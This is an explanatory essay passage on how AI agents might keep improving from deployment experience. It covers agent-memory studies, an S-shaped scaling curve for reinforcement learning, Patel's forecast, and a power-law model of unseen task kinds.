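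Memory can also deteriorate as it grows. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents that kept rewriting their lessons as new experience arrived scored 17 to 38 points lower than agents that summarised all the experience at once. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) followed an agent through 12 rounds of code repair. A skill that helped with one family of bugs could reduce overall performance if the agent also retrieved it for other families. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields. Working through them in order generally helped, but the gain varied widely between models and fields.

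### Where reinforcement learning levels off

Training a model's weights on a fixed set of problems has a more regular curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models mainly on about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through the set repeatedly. They kept back 1,000 of the problems and measured how often the models solved those. With an amount of computing *C*, the success rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve:

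*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

Here *R*₀ is the starting rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the computing at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. With *B* = 2, about the value for the team's best method, the formula gives:

| Computing | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| half of *C*ₘ | 20% |
| *C*ₘ | 50% |
| 2 × *C*ₘ | 80% |
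| 4 × *C*ₘ | 94% |
| 8 × *C*ₘ | 98% |

The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-processor-hour run, and the fit closely predicted the second half. So further training on a fixed set of problems eventually adds almost nothing.

The ceiling depends on the model and the training method as well as the problems. In one set-up, calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model, longer answers and bigger batches also raised it, as did dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

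A fixed set of problems runs out partly because the model learns to solve them. The trainer compares 16 attempts at each problem, and if all 16 succeed, there is no difference to learn from. Customers, however, keep bringing tasks that the agent sometimes fails. Khatri and colleagues state their formula for a fixed model and fixed training data, so it doesn't predict a ceiling for a system whose tasks keep changing.

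New tasks don't guarantee further progress, though. The 1,000 test problems were also new to the model, and its success on them still levelled off. More problems of the same kind might therefore raise that limit only slightly. New tasks help most if they require something the old ones didn't and the agent can already do them occasionally. The model's size would still limit its performance.

A plateau is also hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that it usually appears only after more training than most developers can afford. Before that, a formula with no ceiling, in which each doubling of computing adds the same amount, fits just as well. In the first three rows of the table above, for example, each doubling adds 30 percentage points. Continuing that line would give 110% of the total gain at 4 × *C*ₘ, while the S-shaped curve gives 94%. Early results from a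 deployed agent could likewise fit both a hopeful forecast and a sceptical one.

### Patel's forecast and the replies

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects learning on the job to become the main source of improvement once AI can do nearly all knowledge work. He describes an idea from the researcher Beren Millidge in which specialised agents do jobs and a central model periodically absorbs what they have learned. Patel considers learning on the job essential because jobs require many small skills that differ between workplaces. His example is a biologist who has to recognise a type of immune cell on slides. A developer could train a model to do this, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a separate training project for every such skill would cost too much.

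Despite these high expectations, Patel predicts diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot, and the next 1,000 would each learn less. He doubts the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suspects the gains will follow a power law in the number of copies at work.

He also doubts that the first company to make agents learn this way will gain a large lead over its rivals. He expects the ability to arrive in stages, each of which competitors will copy, with human-level learning perhaps five to ten years away. Earlier advantages that were supposed to compound, such as data from chatbot users, had done very little to reduce competition between AI companies.

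One reply is that some jobs involve many more rare situations than consulting does. In scientific research or physical work, even the billionth copy of an agent might meet something that no other copy has seen. Another is that the last few per cent of a job may be worth more than everything before them, because an agent that can do 95% of the work still needs a person for the rest. Suppose a project has 20 tasks and fails if any one of them fails. An agent that can do 95% of such tasks completes 36% of projects, and one that can do 99% completes 82%. Patel partly agrees, since he thinks the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work.

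In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) gives a reason learning from deployment might stay valuable for a long time. The internet contains an enormous amount of actual code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. A model can read about negotiating without seeing the steps of a real negotiation. Reed argues that developers can't simulate such work either, because it depends on the preferences of people who haven't yet been asked, so models will have to learn from real work. His argument is weakest in programming, where Cursor's agent improved mostly through simulated tasks, and strongest where results depend on how other people react.

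### How much work is of a kind the agent has never seen

In a simple model, kinds of task are ranked from most to least common, and the frequency of the kind at rank *r* is proportional to *r*^(−*a*), where *a* is greater than 1. The disagreement about tails is then about the size of *a*. A few common kinds account for most of the work if *a* is large, but rare kinds make up much of it if *a* is close to 1.

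After *N* tasks, the chance that a kind with frequency *p* has never come up is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about e^(−*Np*). Kinds much more common than one in *N* have therefore almost certainly come up, and much rarer ones almost certainly haven't. The dividing line falls at a rank proportional to *N*^(1/*a*). The kinds beyond any rank *R* together make up a share of the work proportional to *R*^(−(*a* − 1)), so the share of work that is of an unseen kind is proportional to

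*N*^(−(*a* − 1)/*a*)

To halve that share, the operator needs 2^(*a*/(*a* − 1)) times as many tasks. Adding up all the kinds also gives the actual shares:

| *a* | Unseen after 1,000 tasks | Unseen after 1 million | Tasks needed to halve the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.07% | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | 9.4% | 0.9% | 8 times as many |
| 1.2 | 35% | 11% | 64 times as many |
| 1.1 | 60% | 32% | about 2,000 times as many |

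The unseen share is also the chance that the next task will be of a new kind. If each of Patel's consultants did one task, the millionth would have about a 1 in 1,400 chance of getting a new kind of task if *a* = 2, but nearly a 1 in 3 chance if *a* = 1.1. The share follows a power law in every row, so Patel and his critics could agree on the shape of the curve and disagree only about the value of *a*.

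The model mostly supports Patel's view that no company will pull far ahead. Suppose one company has seen 10 million tasks and its rival 1 million. At *a* = 2, the leader has seen the kinds of task that make up an extra 0.05% of the work, which hardly matters. At *a* = 1.1, its lead is 6 percentage points (26% of the work is of kinds it has not seen, compared with 32% for its rival), which is useful but small for ten times the experience.

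Cutting the unseen share from 5% to 1% takes 25 times as many tasks at *a* = 2, about 16,000 times as many at *a* = 1.2 and about 49 million times as many at *a* = 1.1. So if a job has a very long tail, the last few per cent may be extremely valuable but out of reach for an operator that only waits for tasks to come in.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's biggest omission is generalisation. It assumes that the agent fails at every unseen kind of task, but language models do many things correctly the first time. Suppose the agent succeeds at 80% of tasks of unseen kinds. At *a* = 1.1, after a million tasks, unseen kinds would then cause failures in about 6% of all work, instead of 32%. Raising the 80% to 90% would halve these failures, as would doing about 2,000 times as many tasks. For a job with a long tail, better generalisation therefore reduces failures far more than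 additional use does.

Practice at many kinds of work during deployment might make a model better at new kinds. Failures would then fall faster than the formula implies. The evidence from agents with fixed weights is mixed, and it doesn't show what happens when an operator trains the weights on thousands of kinds of task.

Other omissions make the calculation too optimistic. The agent may need many examples to learn a kind of task. If it needs 20, the operator needs very roughly 20 times as many tasks to make the same progress. The agent also learns little from any of them if nobody can tell whether it succeeded. New software and new regulations create new kinds of work, so the unseen share may stop falling.

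The value of *a* also depends on how finely one sorts tasks into kinds. "Edit a spreadsheet" could be one kind or a thousand, and the useful division is one where success at a task carries over to others of the same kind. An operator using such a division could estimate *a* from its own logs by tracking the share of tasks that are the first of their kind. *a* is about 2 if that share falls by about two-thirds when the number of tasks grows tenfold, and about 1.1 if it falls by only a fifth.

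An operator that finds a long tail of rare tasks can also seek them out, whereas the model assumes they arrive at random. It can look for customers in industries its agent hasn't worked in, pay experts to supply unusual cases, or simulate variations of a rare task it has already seen, as Waymo does with rare events on the road.
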